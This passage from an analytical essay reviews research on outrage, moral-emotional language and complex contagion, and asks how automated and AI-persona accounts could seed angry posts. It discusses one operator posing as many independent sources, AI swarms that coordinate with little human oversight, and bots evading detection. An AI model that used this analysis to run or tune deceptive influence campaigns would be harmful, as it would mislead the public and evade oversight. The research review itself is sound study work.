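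The list of moral-emotional words includes some that aren't angry, such as "compassion." When the team looked at anger separately, angrier tweets about climate change got more retweets, but angrier tweets about same-sex marriage got fewer. Only sadness showed the same pattern on all three topics, with sadder tweets getting fewer retweets.

The team also classified users as liberal or conservative by whom they followed. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased retweets more on the poster's own side than on the other side. For same-sex marriage, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the two sides differed. These results are discouraging for an operator who hopes outrage will carry a post into new communities. They don't contradict the Weibo result, though, because a political camp contains millions of people who barely know one another.

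In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) doubted that moral-emotional words really increase sharing. They reproduced the original results from the original data, then applied the method to six other collections of tweets. These words predicted more sharing in only two of them, about Covid-19 and the Mueller report. In the Covid-19 tweets, the association disappeared once they added the controls that Brady's team had used.

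Burton and colleagues then counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet, a deliberately absurd way to predict sharing. Tweets with more of these letters were shared more in four of the six collections, and in five of the six the letter count predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. They argue that large collections of tweets contain many meaningless correlations, so a correlation between wording and retweets proves little. Tweet length may partly explain the result, since a longer tweet has room for more of every letter and more moral-emotional words.

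Researchers also have to choose, for example, which controls to include and whether to drop the most-shared tweets. When Burton and colleagues tried the defensible combinations of such choices on their three largest collections, the effect of moral-emotional words was positive, negative or absent, depending on the collection and the combination.

The original team replied with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the 2017 study on 849,266 messages using methods registered in advance. The topics included Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation, the death of George Floyd and mask-wearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook Twitter*, which covered the work as a preprint. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. The team also combined 27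 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million observations, and found an average increase of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%.

Registering the methods in advance addresses the concern that the result depends on choices made after seeing the data. The meta-analysis also makes it unlikely that the correlation is a fluke of a few topics, but it can't show whether the words cause the sharing. If heated events lead people both to use such words and to share more, most of the 27 studies will be biased in the same way, and averaging them will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

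*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the three original collections and Burton's six, using a language model to identify moral content. Tweets with more moral content got more retweets in seven of the nine collections, and some of the effects were several times larger than the dictionary estimates. This is work in progress, and the comparison of sizes is unreliable because the dictionary estimates seem to mix two measures. For the three original topics, they match the 2017 results for words that are moral but not emotional, while for Covid-19 and the Mueller report they match Burton's results for moral-emotional words. The language model was also only slightly more accurate than the dictionaries at telling whether a tweet was moral, at 72% against 68% to 70%. The results also don't isolate the effect of anger, since moral content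 can be free of it.

Experiments offer better evidence of cause. Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, found that moral-emotional language made people more likely to say they would share a message. People who shared such messages were seen as more loyal by their own side, but as less open-minded and less worth talking to by the other. That may help explain why these messages do better among allies. Saying one would share a message is easier than sharing it, so the effect on actual sharing could be smaller.

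The best current estimate is therefore that each moral-emotional word is associated with about 12% more sharing, and part of that association is probably causal. If all of it were causal, adding two such words to a post that would otherwise get 50 reposts would bring it to about 63, but a post that would have got none would still get none. The estimate already covers all the reposts a message receives, so it shouldn't be applied again at each step of a cascade.

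### Outrage and misinformation

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied outrage more directly. They defined it as the mix of anger and disgust people feel at a perceived moral wrong. They analysed 1,063,298 links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets from 2017 and 2020–21. On Facebook they counted Anger reactions, and on Twitter they looked for outrage in the replies. They classed a link as misinformation if it came from a source that professional assessors rated low-quality, so some of these links may have led to accurate articles.

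Misinformation sources drew more outrage than trustworthy sources on both platforms. This was true even among links posted by the Internet Research Agency, which presumably chose them all to provoke people. On Twitter, the odds of an outraged reply were 2.66 times as high for the agency's links to misinformation sources as for its links to trustworthy ones.

Links and tweets that drew more outrage also got more shares, whether the source was trustworthy or not. Part of this could be because widely shared tweets get more replies, which makes it more likely that at least one is outraged. This is less of a concern on Facebook, where the association remained after McLoughlin and colleagues controlled for audience size.

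McLoughlin and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments. In one, 730 Americans rated how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines, some true and some false, which the team had chosen to evoke either high or low outrage. People were more willing to share the high-outrage headlines (coefficient 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.40). They were about equally willing to share true and false headlines, and the team found no sign that outrage increased sharing of one more than the other.

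In the second experiment, 745 people judged whether the headlines were accurate. Outrage made no significant difference to how well they told true from false, though the estimate was imprecise. Outrage seems to make people more eager to share headlines without making them noticeably worse at judging accuracy. Consistent with this, Facebook links with more Anger reactions also got more shares from people who hadn't opened them, as did links with more of other emotional reactions.

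The headline experiment is the most relevant evidence here for influence campaigns because it links outrage to willingness to share. It also suggests that a campaign would gain as much from true stories that outrage people as from false ones. But it measured only intentions to share, and it varied the headline rather than the sender, so it is still unclear whether outrage makes people more willing to share a stranger's post in particular.

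### When positive posts do better

Anger's advantage also depends on the topic. In the 2017 study by Brady and colleagues, each positive moral-emotional word in a tweet about same-sex marriage was associated with 92% more retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. Most people tweeting about it at the time were celebrating, with hashtags such as #lovewins. In tweets about climate change, each negative word was associated with 31% more retweets, while positive words made no clear difference.

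*Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* reports the opposite result. It compares tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, which were mostly negative, with tweets about same-sex marriage, which were mostly positive, and finds that negativity spread more for both topics. The findings on same-sex marriage may differ because this study scored the emotional tone of whole tweets instead of counting moral-emotional words. For the Ferguson tweets, the link between negativity and retweets was statistically clear but small.

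Ferrara and Yang observed what people tweeted after reading their feeds, and also found that users were much more likely to adopt positive emotion than negative emotion. In another of their Twitter studies, which Fan and colleagues cite, people were more likely to share positive content, but negative messages spread faster. If this pattern holds for campaigns, an angry post could reach more people than a cheerful one in the first few hours but fewer in the end.

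## One exposure or several: when scattered sources are enough

Whether people share an angry post may also depend on how many accounts they see it from. Petra might pass on the bus-fare complaint as soon as Tom shares it, or she might wait until someone else she follows has shared it too. An operator who scatters automated accounts thinly is assuming that most people will share a post after seeing it from just one account.

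### Two rules for sharing

In simple contagion, each exposure has its own chance of causing a share. If that chance is p, the chance that someone has shared after x exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^x

If p is 2%, the probability is 2% after one exposure and about 10% after five, whether five accounts post once each or one account posts five times.

In complex contagion, the number of sources matters, not the number of exposures. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007), which introduced the term, mostly uses a strict version in which people always share once a set number of their contacts, called the threshold, have shared, and never before. With a threshold of two, Petra won't share the complaint if only Tom posts it, even five times, but she will as soon as a second person she follows posts it.

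Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might want several sources. Joining a strike is more worthwhile when others have joined. A surprising story is more credible when several people tell it, since one person alone could have made it up. A movement seems more legitimate when friends take part. And emotions can build up in a crowd. Centola and Macy expect people to want confirmation most when a story comes from a distant contact, which would hinder a campaign that relies on weak ties.

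### Why one weak tie may not be enough

Centola and Macy call a tie "long" if it links people who would otherwise be many steps apart. Weak ties tend to be long, which is why Granovetter thought they would help anything spread. Centola and Macy agree about diseases and news of job openings. But a single long tie provides only one source, so it can't carry a complex contagion. If Petra needs two sources, the bus-fare complaint stops with her and reaches five people instead of ten.

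In a circle of 16 people, each linked to the two nearest people on either side, a contagion with a threshold of one can jump across along a single long tie. A complex contagion with a threshold of two needs three long ties. Two reach the same person on the far side, who is persuaded, and the third reaches that person's neighbour, who now has two sources as well. The pair can then persuade the people next to them. In general, a threshold of *a* requires *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, so a threshold of three requires six. Centola and Macy call such a group of ties a wide bridge. Long ties placed at random rarely land close enough together to form one.

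They also simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and replaced some of the local ties with random long ones. A contagion with a threshold of two reached nearly everyone until about 10% of the ties were random, and beyond that it almost always failed. A smaller number of long ties sped it up. With a threshold of three, the limit was about 3%.

Part of the harm came from removing the local ties that had been carrying the contagion. An automated account avoids this problem because it leaves people's existing ties in place, but it is limited by being only one source.

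### When a few people share early

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, got the opposite result by changing one assumption. In their model, people always adopt a behaviour once two of their contacts have, but they also have a small chance, q, of adopting it after only one has. On a circle of 1,000 people, long ties sped up the contagion once q was above about 0.7%. This minimum q falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the network.

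Early adopters carry the contagion past gaps where a local tie is missing. As the group of adopters grows, more long ties lead out of it, and eventually two of them happen to reach the same distant person. That person then has two sources and can restart the contagion there.

Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from US colleges on Facebook, with q set to 5%. In all five sets of networks, replacing 10% of the ties with random ones shortened the average time to reach 90% of people. They argue that some early adoption is realistic because, in the studies they reviewed, one more contact who had adopted something raised the adoption rate by less than a factor of five, whereas a strict threshold would raise it from zero to 100%.

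Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, modelled people who adopt a behaviour with one probability below the threshold and a higher probability above it, across the full range of both probabilities. Clustered networks, in which a person's contacts tend to know each other, provide more reinforcement, while random ties reach more people. Even in the conditions that most favoured clustering, clustered networks did better by a 5% margin in only 22% of the combinations. Some combinations are surely more common than others, so the share of real behaviours that clustering helps could differ from 22%. Clustering also helped more often when people influenced their contacts only briefly, as is probably true of a post that soon sinks down the feed.

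These results are less encouraging for scattered accounts than they look. When the threshold was above one, all three teams started their contagions from seeds that were next to each other. Centola and Macy, for example, activated one person and all of that person's neighbours. The simulations therefore show that long ties can help a contagion that has already taken hold somewhere. A lone seed among strangers depends entirely on people who will share after a single exposure.

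### The same views, scattered or concentrated

Suppose a campaign gets 2,000 views and each one goes to a random person in a population of 10,000. The average is m = 0.2 views per person. If the views are independent of each other, the number each person gets follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events:

- The chance of seeing the post at least once is 1 − e^(−m), or 18.1%.
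- The chance of seeing it at least twice is 1 − e^(−m) − m·e^(−m), or 1.75%.

About 1,813 people therefore see the post at least once, and 175 see it at least twice. If the same 2,000 views go to a population of 1,000, about 865 people see it at least once and 594 at least twice.

This example uses invented percentages to turn views into shares. Under simple contagion, each view has a 1% chance of causing a share. Under complex contagion, 5% of the people who see the post from two or more sources share it, and nobody else does.

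| Views | Population | See it at least once | See it at least twice | Shares, simple | Shares, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,813 | 175 | 20 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 865 | 594 | 20 | 30 |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | 3,297 | 616 | 40 | 31 |

Under simple contagion, scattering the views barely reduces the number of shares and more than doubles the number of people reached. Under complex contagion, it cuts the number of shares by about 70%. An operator could make up for this loss with more views, although adding accounts doesn't guarantee them. Under complex contagion, 4,000 scattered views produce about as many shares as the original 2,000 concentrated ones and reach nearly four times as many people.

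The example assumes that everyone is equally likely to get each view, but real exposure is more uneven because some people spend far more time online. If all 2,000 views went to the more active half of the 10,000 people, about 1,648 would see the post at least once and 308 at least twice. The example also assumes that every view comes from a different, independent source. If one account supplied all of them, nobody would have two sources, however often they saw the post.

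### An experiment with Twitter bots

In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017), Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues tested whether real users' retweeting depends on the number of sources they see a message from. Students at the Technical University of Denmark created 39 Twitter bots that posed as people in the San Francisco Bay Area and had about 25,000 followers in total. Many people followed several of the bots, so the team could compare the effects of one source and several.

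In November and early December 2014, the bots promoted eight new hashtags. Most were positive or light-hearted, such as #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger, and one spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. The experiment predates today's language models. Students wrote the original tweets about each hashtag, and software retweeted them.

The team then fitted two models to the retweets. The simple model gave every exposure the same independent chance of causing a retweet. The complex model counted distinct sources, and the chance of a retweet rose slowly at first and then faster near a threshold. The team couldn't tell which tweets people had seen, so they repeated the comparison under a range of assumptions. The complex model fitted better under every assumption they tried, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

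This is good evidence against the simple model, but weaker evidence for a threshold. The simple model underestimated retweets after a few exposures and overestimated them after many. We'd expect this pattern if a second tweet from the same bot added little, whether or not people have thresholds. The two models also differ in both what they count and the shape of the curve, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. And the team didn't randomly choose who followed several bots. People willing to follow many unfamiliar accounts may already have been more likely to retweet.

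### An experiment with Facebook links

In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (2012), Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues did randomize exposure, for 253 million Facebook users over seven weeks in 2010. When a user's friend shared a link, the researchers randomly either allowed it to appear in the user's News Feed or hid it. Users shared 0.191% of the links their feeds could show and 0.025% of the hidden links, which they must have found some other way. Exposure made sharing about seven times as likely, but sharing was still rare. At these rates, the 2,000 views in the example would cause only about three extra shares.

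A close friend had more influence than a distant one. Users were 2.83 times as likely to share a link from a friend who had recently left three comments on their posts as one from a friend who had left none. But users had so many more weak ties, friends they hadn't recently interacted with, that these accounted for most of the sharing the feed caused. This held for all four of the team's measures of tie strength, which included private messages and appearing in the same photos.

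Bakshy and colleagues conclude that simple contagion drives most of the spread of information on Facebook. One source was clearly enough for many shares. However, only 4.2% of the links in people's feeds came from more than one friend, so most sharing would have followed a single source even if additional sources had a strong effect. Seeing a link in the feed caused more additional sharing when more friends had shared it. This could be reinforcement, or links shared by several friends may have been more interesting to that group. People whose feeds hid a link were also more likely to share it when more of their friends had.

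The weak ties in this experiment were also people the user had accepted as friends, so a link from an unknown account might have less influence than one from a half-forgotten classmate.

### Which rule fits angry posts?

Fan and colleagues' spreading model assumes simple contagion, since one angry neighbour can be enough. This is plausible for forwarding. In *Complex Contagions*, a review of a decade of research, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2017) argue that share and retweet buttons let information spread as a simple contagion because pressing them takes almost no effort.

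People seem to wait for more of their friends to act first when an action takes effort or exposes them to criticism. In March 2013, 3 million Facebook users changed their profile picture to an equals sign to support same-sex marriage. According to a study that Guilbeault and colleagues describe, they did so after seeing an average of eight friends do it. In a study of hashtags in Nigeria, almost 60% of late adopters of political hashtags had at least two friends who already used them, compared with less than 10% for news hashtags. Using a political hashtag can alienate friends and, in some countries, attract the government's attention. But politically active people also tend to befriend each other, so these figures don't prove that anyone needed two sources.

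Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media*, found a similar divide in about 905 million events from six platforms, including Weibo and Twitter. Complex contagion better explained about half of the individual hashtags and topics they tested. The popular hashtags that fitted simple contagion were mostly about music, films and television, while those that fitted complex contagion included many about political controversies. The team inferred the type of contagion from the size and timing of bursts of posts, without knowing who had seen what, so this evidence is only suggestive.

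Researchers can also mistake complex contagion for simple contagion when they miss some exposures. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make*, a 2025 review of interacting contagions, describes missing data as an enduring problem in this research. Someone who seems to have shared a post after one exposure may also have heard about it in a private message or on television.

None of these studies varied the number of sources for angry posts in particular. The best guess is that one source is often enough for people to repost infuriating news, though more sources probably help. People are more likely to need several before they publicly take a side in a dispute or join a protest. Much political anger is of this second kind, and the suggestion that WeChat users hold back from sharing anger because it seems aggressive is another reason to think people may need several sources. A campaign that only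 wants people to see an angry story could therefore scatter its accounts more thinly than one that wants people to act on it.

### One operator posing as many sources

Complex contagion requires "independent reinforcement from multiple peers" (*Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, 2026). If two of Petra's acquaintances separately complain about bus fares, that is better evidence of a problem than one acquaintance complaining from two accounts. But Petra can't allow for this if she doesn't know that the same person runs both accounts.

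Schroeder and colleagues (2025) warn that a single operator could use thousands of AI personas to make it look as if many independent people agree. They expect this to be persuasive because people rely more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. The Twitter experiment is a small precedent, since one team controlled all 39 bots, yet a model that counted each bot as a separate source still predicted retweets well.

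The contagion models treat each source as someone who decided for themselves to share. When one operator controls five accounts, a single decision creates five apparent sources, and a post can pass people's thresholds without any real support. The Weibo result doesn't cover this effect, which automation could add, though people have long run fake accounts by hand.

Imitating a crowd works only if the same people see several of the accounts. In the example, 2,000 views scattered over 10,000 people give only 175 of them a second exposure. With a fixed number of views, a campaign therefore has to trade off reaching more strangers against imitating a crowd. Repeat exposure here depends on how many people the views are spread over, not on how closely connected they are. If the smaller population of 1,000 consisted of ten unconnected communities of 100, and each community got 200 views, about 594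 people would still see the post at least twice.

Strangers may also have less influence than friends. In one simulation, Centola and Macy gave long ties half the weight of local ones, so two acquaintances had as much influence as one close friend. Long ties then hindered the spread of even those contagions that had previously needed only one source.

Fake sources also help only with the people who see them. Suppose Petra shares the complaint because two automated accounts posted it. Her neighbours see only her share. If they also need two sources, the complaint spreads no further through them unless the automated accounts reach them too or someone else they follow shares it.

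## What changes when the first posts come from automated accounts

Automation chiefly changes the first step in a post's spread, from the automated account to the first real person who shares it. Suppose Mira is an automated account, and Tom shares its complaint about bus fares. Petra then gets the complaint from Tom, and her neighbours get it from Petra. These later steps are between people, so the research on anger, weak ties and repeated exposure applies to them no less than before.

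The first step still affects the size of the whole cascade. If people are half as willing to share a post from an automated account as from a person, half as many branches start. Each branch can grow as large as usual, so under simple contagion the post reaches roughly half as many people beyond its first viewers. Later steps can be affected too, because a repost usually shows who wrote the original. Petra could look at Mira's profile, decide it's fake and not share the complaint.

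### What links a new account has

Fan and colleagues measured weak ties on Weibo in a network that real users had built by choosing whom to follow. Even when two users barely knew each other, one had decided to follow the other and hadn't stopped. A new automated account has no such links, so the Weibo result doesn't yet apply to it.

An automated account can try to gain followers, but they may not be people. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* ran neutral automated accounts on Twitter and found that bots made up a larger share of their followers than of the accounts they followed. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups that mix people and machines, also reports that Twitter bots attract fewer followers than people do. In one political debate it cites, 19% of interactions went from bots to people and only 3%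 from people to bots.

An account can also reply to or mention strangers, which may show a post to people who never followed the account. But those strangers didn't choose the contact, and we can't tell from the Weibo study whether anger spreads through such contact more readily than joy.

Much of this handicap comes from the accounts being new rather than automated, since a fake account run by a person also starts with no followers. A campaign whose first posts come from people has an advantage at the first step mainly if it can use accounts that already have an audience, such as those of sympathetic activists or paid influencers.

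### An account that never calms down

An automated account can post angrily without feeling anything. It doesn't tire, and nobody can calm it down or persuade it. It can go on complaining about bus fares for months, whereas an angry commuter might lose interest after two days.

Automated accounts can post angry messages without feeling angry, and a stranger's good argument won't make them stop. This makes them very different from ordinary users, but less different from people whose job is to write furious posts, who don't need to feel furious and won't be argued out of posting either. Automation makes that persistence cheaper.

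A bot's persistence may even backfire. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) simulated people arranged in a ring, each linked to their nearest neighbours and holding a set of beliefs. At each step, one person tells a neighbour about a belief on which they disagree. The chance that the neighbour adopts it equals the fraction of beliefs the two already share. A bot can send its beliefs to the people it is linked to, but its own beliefs never change.

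Suppose Tom and Petra agree on four beliefs out of five. If a very active bot changes three of those four in Tom, they share only one belief, and Petra has a 20% chance of adopting the next thing he tells her. If a less active bot changes just one, they still share three, and the chance is 60%. The more active bot changes more of Tom's beliefs but makes him less likely to persuade the people he used to agree with.

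In the simulations, bots that posted less often or had fewer links could spread their beliefs further than more active, better-connected ones. Highly active bots ended up with fewer converts even among their own contacts. Keijzer and Mäs think this is because people drop a new belief when none of their friends reinforce it.

The model is about beliefs that change slowly, so it fits a campaign that tries to shift opinion over months better than it fits a single angry post. Petra can share a story about bus fares without changing her mind about anything. But the model shows that an operator can't assume an automated account will gain influence by posting more.

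### The case for greater power

Schroeder and colleagues make the strongest case that automated accounts could outdo human-run ones in a 2025 paper. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

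Three of these abilities are directly relevant to the first step. An account with a persistent identity could become a regular in a community and gain followers who chose to follow it, which would give it the real weak ties that a new account lacks. Varied content would let many accounts make the same complaint in words that suit different groups. A campaign that adapts to feedback could drop the versions people ignore and repeat the ones they share.

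The evidence for these abilities is uneven. The 2026 paper by Schroeder and colleagues describes experiments in which small language models running on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voice of an assigned persona. It also cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. So AI can produce large amounts of varied, credible political text. But it is still a projection that automated accounts can win a community's trust over months or coordinate a large campaign with little supervision.

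Varied content also has limits. Language models are weaker in many African languages than in English, and according to the 2026 paper, the resulting factual and cultural mistakes can reveal that a persona is fake. An operator can hire local people to fix these mistakes, but then the campaign is AI-assisted rather than automated.

Adaptation needs an audience to learn from. The 2025 paper suggests that, with sufficient signals, swarms might run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions at machine speed. But shares are rare, so each test takes a lot of views. Suppose 0.2% of people who see one version of a post share it, which is close to the rate in the Facebook link experiment, and a better version would get 0.24%. By a standard rule of thumb for experiments, the number of views needed for each version is about

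16 · p / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the gap between them. With p at 0.0022 and d at 0.0004, the test needs about 220,000 views per version. Even detecting a doubling of the rate to 0.4% would take about 12,000. Likes and replies are more common than shares and would give quicker feedback, though people don't necessarily share a version that draws angry replies. Adaptation is therefore likely to help accounts that already have an audience much more than accounts that have none.

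According to the 2025 paper, if AI-written posts flood people's feeds, users may rely on signs of trust such as follower counts, verification badges and fame. A new automated account has none of these, so the first step could become harder for all campaigns as more of them use such accounts.

### Does AI writing carry anger as human writing does?

An angry post benefits from anger's advantages only if readers recognise it as angry or become angry themselves. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found that emotional tone was one of the main things that distinguished AI writing from human writing. They had nine language models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each time imitating a particular user. They then trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones.

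When the models worked from a description of the user's personality, a classifier could easily identify their replies. It was right at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the team tuned the models to sound more like the users, accuracy was still 70–80%. Toxicity (how rude or abusive a reply was) was among the most useful clues for nearly all the models. On X and Reddit, it became relatively more useful after tuning, as the models improved in other respects.

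This is weaker evidence about angry campaigns than it first appears. The ranking of clues for telling AI replies from human ones shows that the two differed in toxicity, but not which was more toxic. The models were also imitating people's everyday replies and hadn't been asked to sound angry. Eight of the nine were small, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024. All are far behind the leading models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with those. The results therefore don't show that current AI can't write convincing anger.

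Two studies from 2026 are relevant, though neither tests a campaign. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines a social network whose users are all AI agents. Toxic posts there contained significantly more anger and disgust than posts overall. Language models therefore do produce angry text in such settings, but this doesn't show whether the text would anger human readers.

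In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release. The average comment became less toxic after the release, a drop about as large as moving from the middle of the range to the bottom fifth. The team found no notable relationship between signs of AI use and the emotions comments expressed. Toxicity also fell in comments that people seemed to have written themselves, so AI's milder wording can't be the whole explanation.

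The Reddit users were ordinary people who presumably wanted help with a comment, whereas a campaign operator would ask for outrage. The Reddit results therefore indicate how AI writes by default, but they are a poor guide to what a campaign could get from it. Reporting infuriating news calmly, as in "fares will rise by 30% on Monday", also takes no emotional skill.

Readers, unlike classifiers, have trouble recognising AI text. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), more than 1,000 people tried to tell bots' posts from human ones in discussion threads and did poorly, although reading AI text made some of them uncomfortable. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed people real and AI-written Reddit discussions, asked them to pick out the human conversation, and concluded that language models can write realistic discussions.

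AI wording doesn't seem to put readers off, at least when it appears under a real person's name. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored AI's contribution to 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared posts by the same author, which removes differences in fame and following between authors. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held across the whole scale, an entirely AI-written post would get about 16% more than one written without AI.

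Most of the gain came from AI-assisted posts being longer and having fewer links. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for such features, the AI score made almost no difference to total engagement. LinkedIn is also a professional network, where heavy AI users wrote about politics in only 1.6% of their posts. The study counted reactions and comments rather than reposts. Still, the study suggests that an automated account's main handicap is its lack of standing, and that the quality of its writing matters less.

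### How people treat accounts they suspect

In experiments that Wu and colleagues summarize, people thought worse of messages, and of their senders, when they believed AI had helped write the messages. Labels that disclosed AI content reduced engagement on TikTok. People were also less willing to share news headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. If people recognise a campaign's accounts as automated, they will therefore probably share its first posts less, although these experiments didn't look at angry posts in particular.

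Tsvetkova and colleagues report that people respond to machines with weaker social emotions, including anger, than they do to other people. An insult from a known bot may not hurt much. But many angry posts are about a third party, and someone who reads about a bus company's fares can be furious at the company whether a person or a bot wrote the post. People can also pick up emotion from a source they know is automated. On Reddit, users who replied to openly automated joke accounts echoed the mood and wording of the accounts' posts.

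So it matters how often people become suspicious, and of whom. Elmas (2026) studied this in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, using the logs of Botometer, a public website that estimated how likely a Twitter account was to be automated. Removing bulk queries by researchers and software left nearly 1.2 million checks between September 2020 and June 2023.

Most of the accounts people checked weren't new. The typical checked account was almost four years old, about twice the age of the typical account in a comparison group that was tweeting at the time. Accounts no more than 30 days old made up 4.4% of those checked and 9.2% of the comparison group. Checked accounts had also posted more and had more followers (a median of 591, compared with 154). People were more likely to check an account on days when it was unusually active.

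This could mean that new accounts arouse little suspicion, or only that few people notice them and so few check them. More worrying for an operator, suspicion may grow with success, because an account that posts constantly and gains followers becomes more like the accounts people check. Botometer's users were unusually curious about bots, and the logs end before AI-written posts became common, so people may judge accounts differently now.

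Experience with bots may help people recognise them. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) tested how well people could recognise bots that learn from the responses they get. People who liked or followed bots more often were better at spotting them, as were people whom bots contacted more often. The study interprets this as learning from experience. It may also be that people who use social media more attentively both encounter more bots and recognise them more easily.

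Real users can also come under suspicion. Elmas describes research showing that Twitter users increasingly called each other bots to discredit political opponents, so a real person who starts an angry thread may also be called a bot. In another experiment Elmas cites, labelling some posts as AI-generated made the unlabelled posts nearby seem more authentic. If a platform labels only some automated accounts, the unlabelled ones might seem more credible.

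### What earlier bots achieved

Before language models, bots mostly helped to spread other people's posts, so evidence about them is an imperfect guide to what happens when automated accounts write the first posts. In *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) analysed nearly 4 million Twitter posts about the Catalan independence referendum of 1 October 2017. They classified almost a third of the users as bots, and these accounts produced 23.6% of all posts and 38.8% of replies.

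Within a core of users who interacted in more than one way, people had an average PageRank 1.8 times that of bots. PageRank is a score that is higher for accounts that receive attention from other important accounts. But bots directed much of their activity at the best-connected people, and they exposed supporters of independence to negative and inflammatory content. A cluster of hashtags around #sonunesbesties ("they are beasts") came only from bots.

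Stella and colleagues conclude that bots increased people's exposure to such content and could have worsened the conflict. They didn't measure whether anyone became angrier as a result. Their data also suggest that bots mostly followed the human mood and amplified existing anger far more than they started it. About three-quarters of the interactions from bots to people were retweets of those people's posts. On the day of the referendum, when police violence drew outrage, the tone of bots' retweets and mentions of people turned negative at the same time as the tone among people.

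*Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) returns to the Catalan referendum and adds France's Yellow Vest protests of 2018. The researchers separated out verified Twitter accounts that behaved like bots, most of which belonged to news organizations, journalists and public figures. These made up less than 1% of accounts but were by far the most likely to be retweeted relative to their numbers, even after the researchers controlled for follower counts. Negative tweets got slightly more retweets than positive ones.

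After adjusting for audience size and activity, the later study found that unverified bots got slightly more retweets than ordinary human accounts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2018 study, which measured an account's position within a tightly connected core. An account can be on the edge of a network and still get more retweets than other accounts with equally few followers.

The bots' advantage over ordinary users could also come from classification errors. González-Bailón and De Domenico labelled about four in ten accounts as unverified bots, whereas Tsvetkova and colleagues cite estimates that 9–15% of Twitter users are bots. Political debates may attract more bots than usual, but some of these accounts probably belonged to very active people, who would then account for part of the bots' apparent success. González-Bailón and De Domenico warn that their classifier may be less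 reliable on new data.

Bots weren't always angrier than people. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* found that a few bots produced a disproportionate share of the Twitter discussion, but used less toxic language than people did. Bots that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory had less impact per account than other bots, probably because many of their followers already agreed with them. Gaining followers isn't enough to bring a message to a new audience if those followers all come from one camp.

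The rule that automation changes only the first step may have one exception. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, studied retweet networks around the Black Lives Matter protests of June 2020. The more a user's contacts had interacted with bots at the peak of the protests, the more the links among those contacts had thinned by September. The same was true of whole communities, and the losses were concentrated among the movement's supporters.

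The study can't show that bots caused this. The busiest hashtags may have attracted both bots and people who came together for a day and would have drifted apart anyway. The classifier also labelled 55% of the core accounts as bots, so some of the supposed exposure to bots may have been contact with very active people. But if bots do weaken the links between people, they remove some of the overlapping contacts through which people see a post from several sources. An operator relying on complex contagion to spread angry posts would then weaken the network the campaign depended on.

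## How ranking systems decide which strangers see an angry post

In the Weibo team's spreading model, an emotion can move only along links between users. This fits a feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, as feeds did before platforms adopted ranking systems (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Twitter introduced its ranking system in 2016, the year after the Weibo data end.

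X (formerly Twitter) opens by default on its For You feed. This feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, though users can switch to a feed of followed accounts. Petra could therefore see Mira's complaint about bus fares even if she had never heard of Mira and nobody she follows had shared it, in which case the complaint would have reached her without crossing any tie.

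### From thousands of posts to 35

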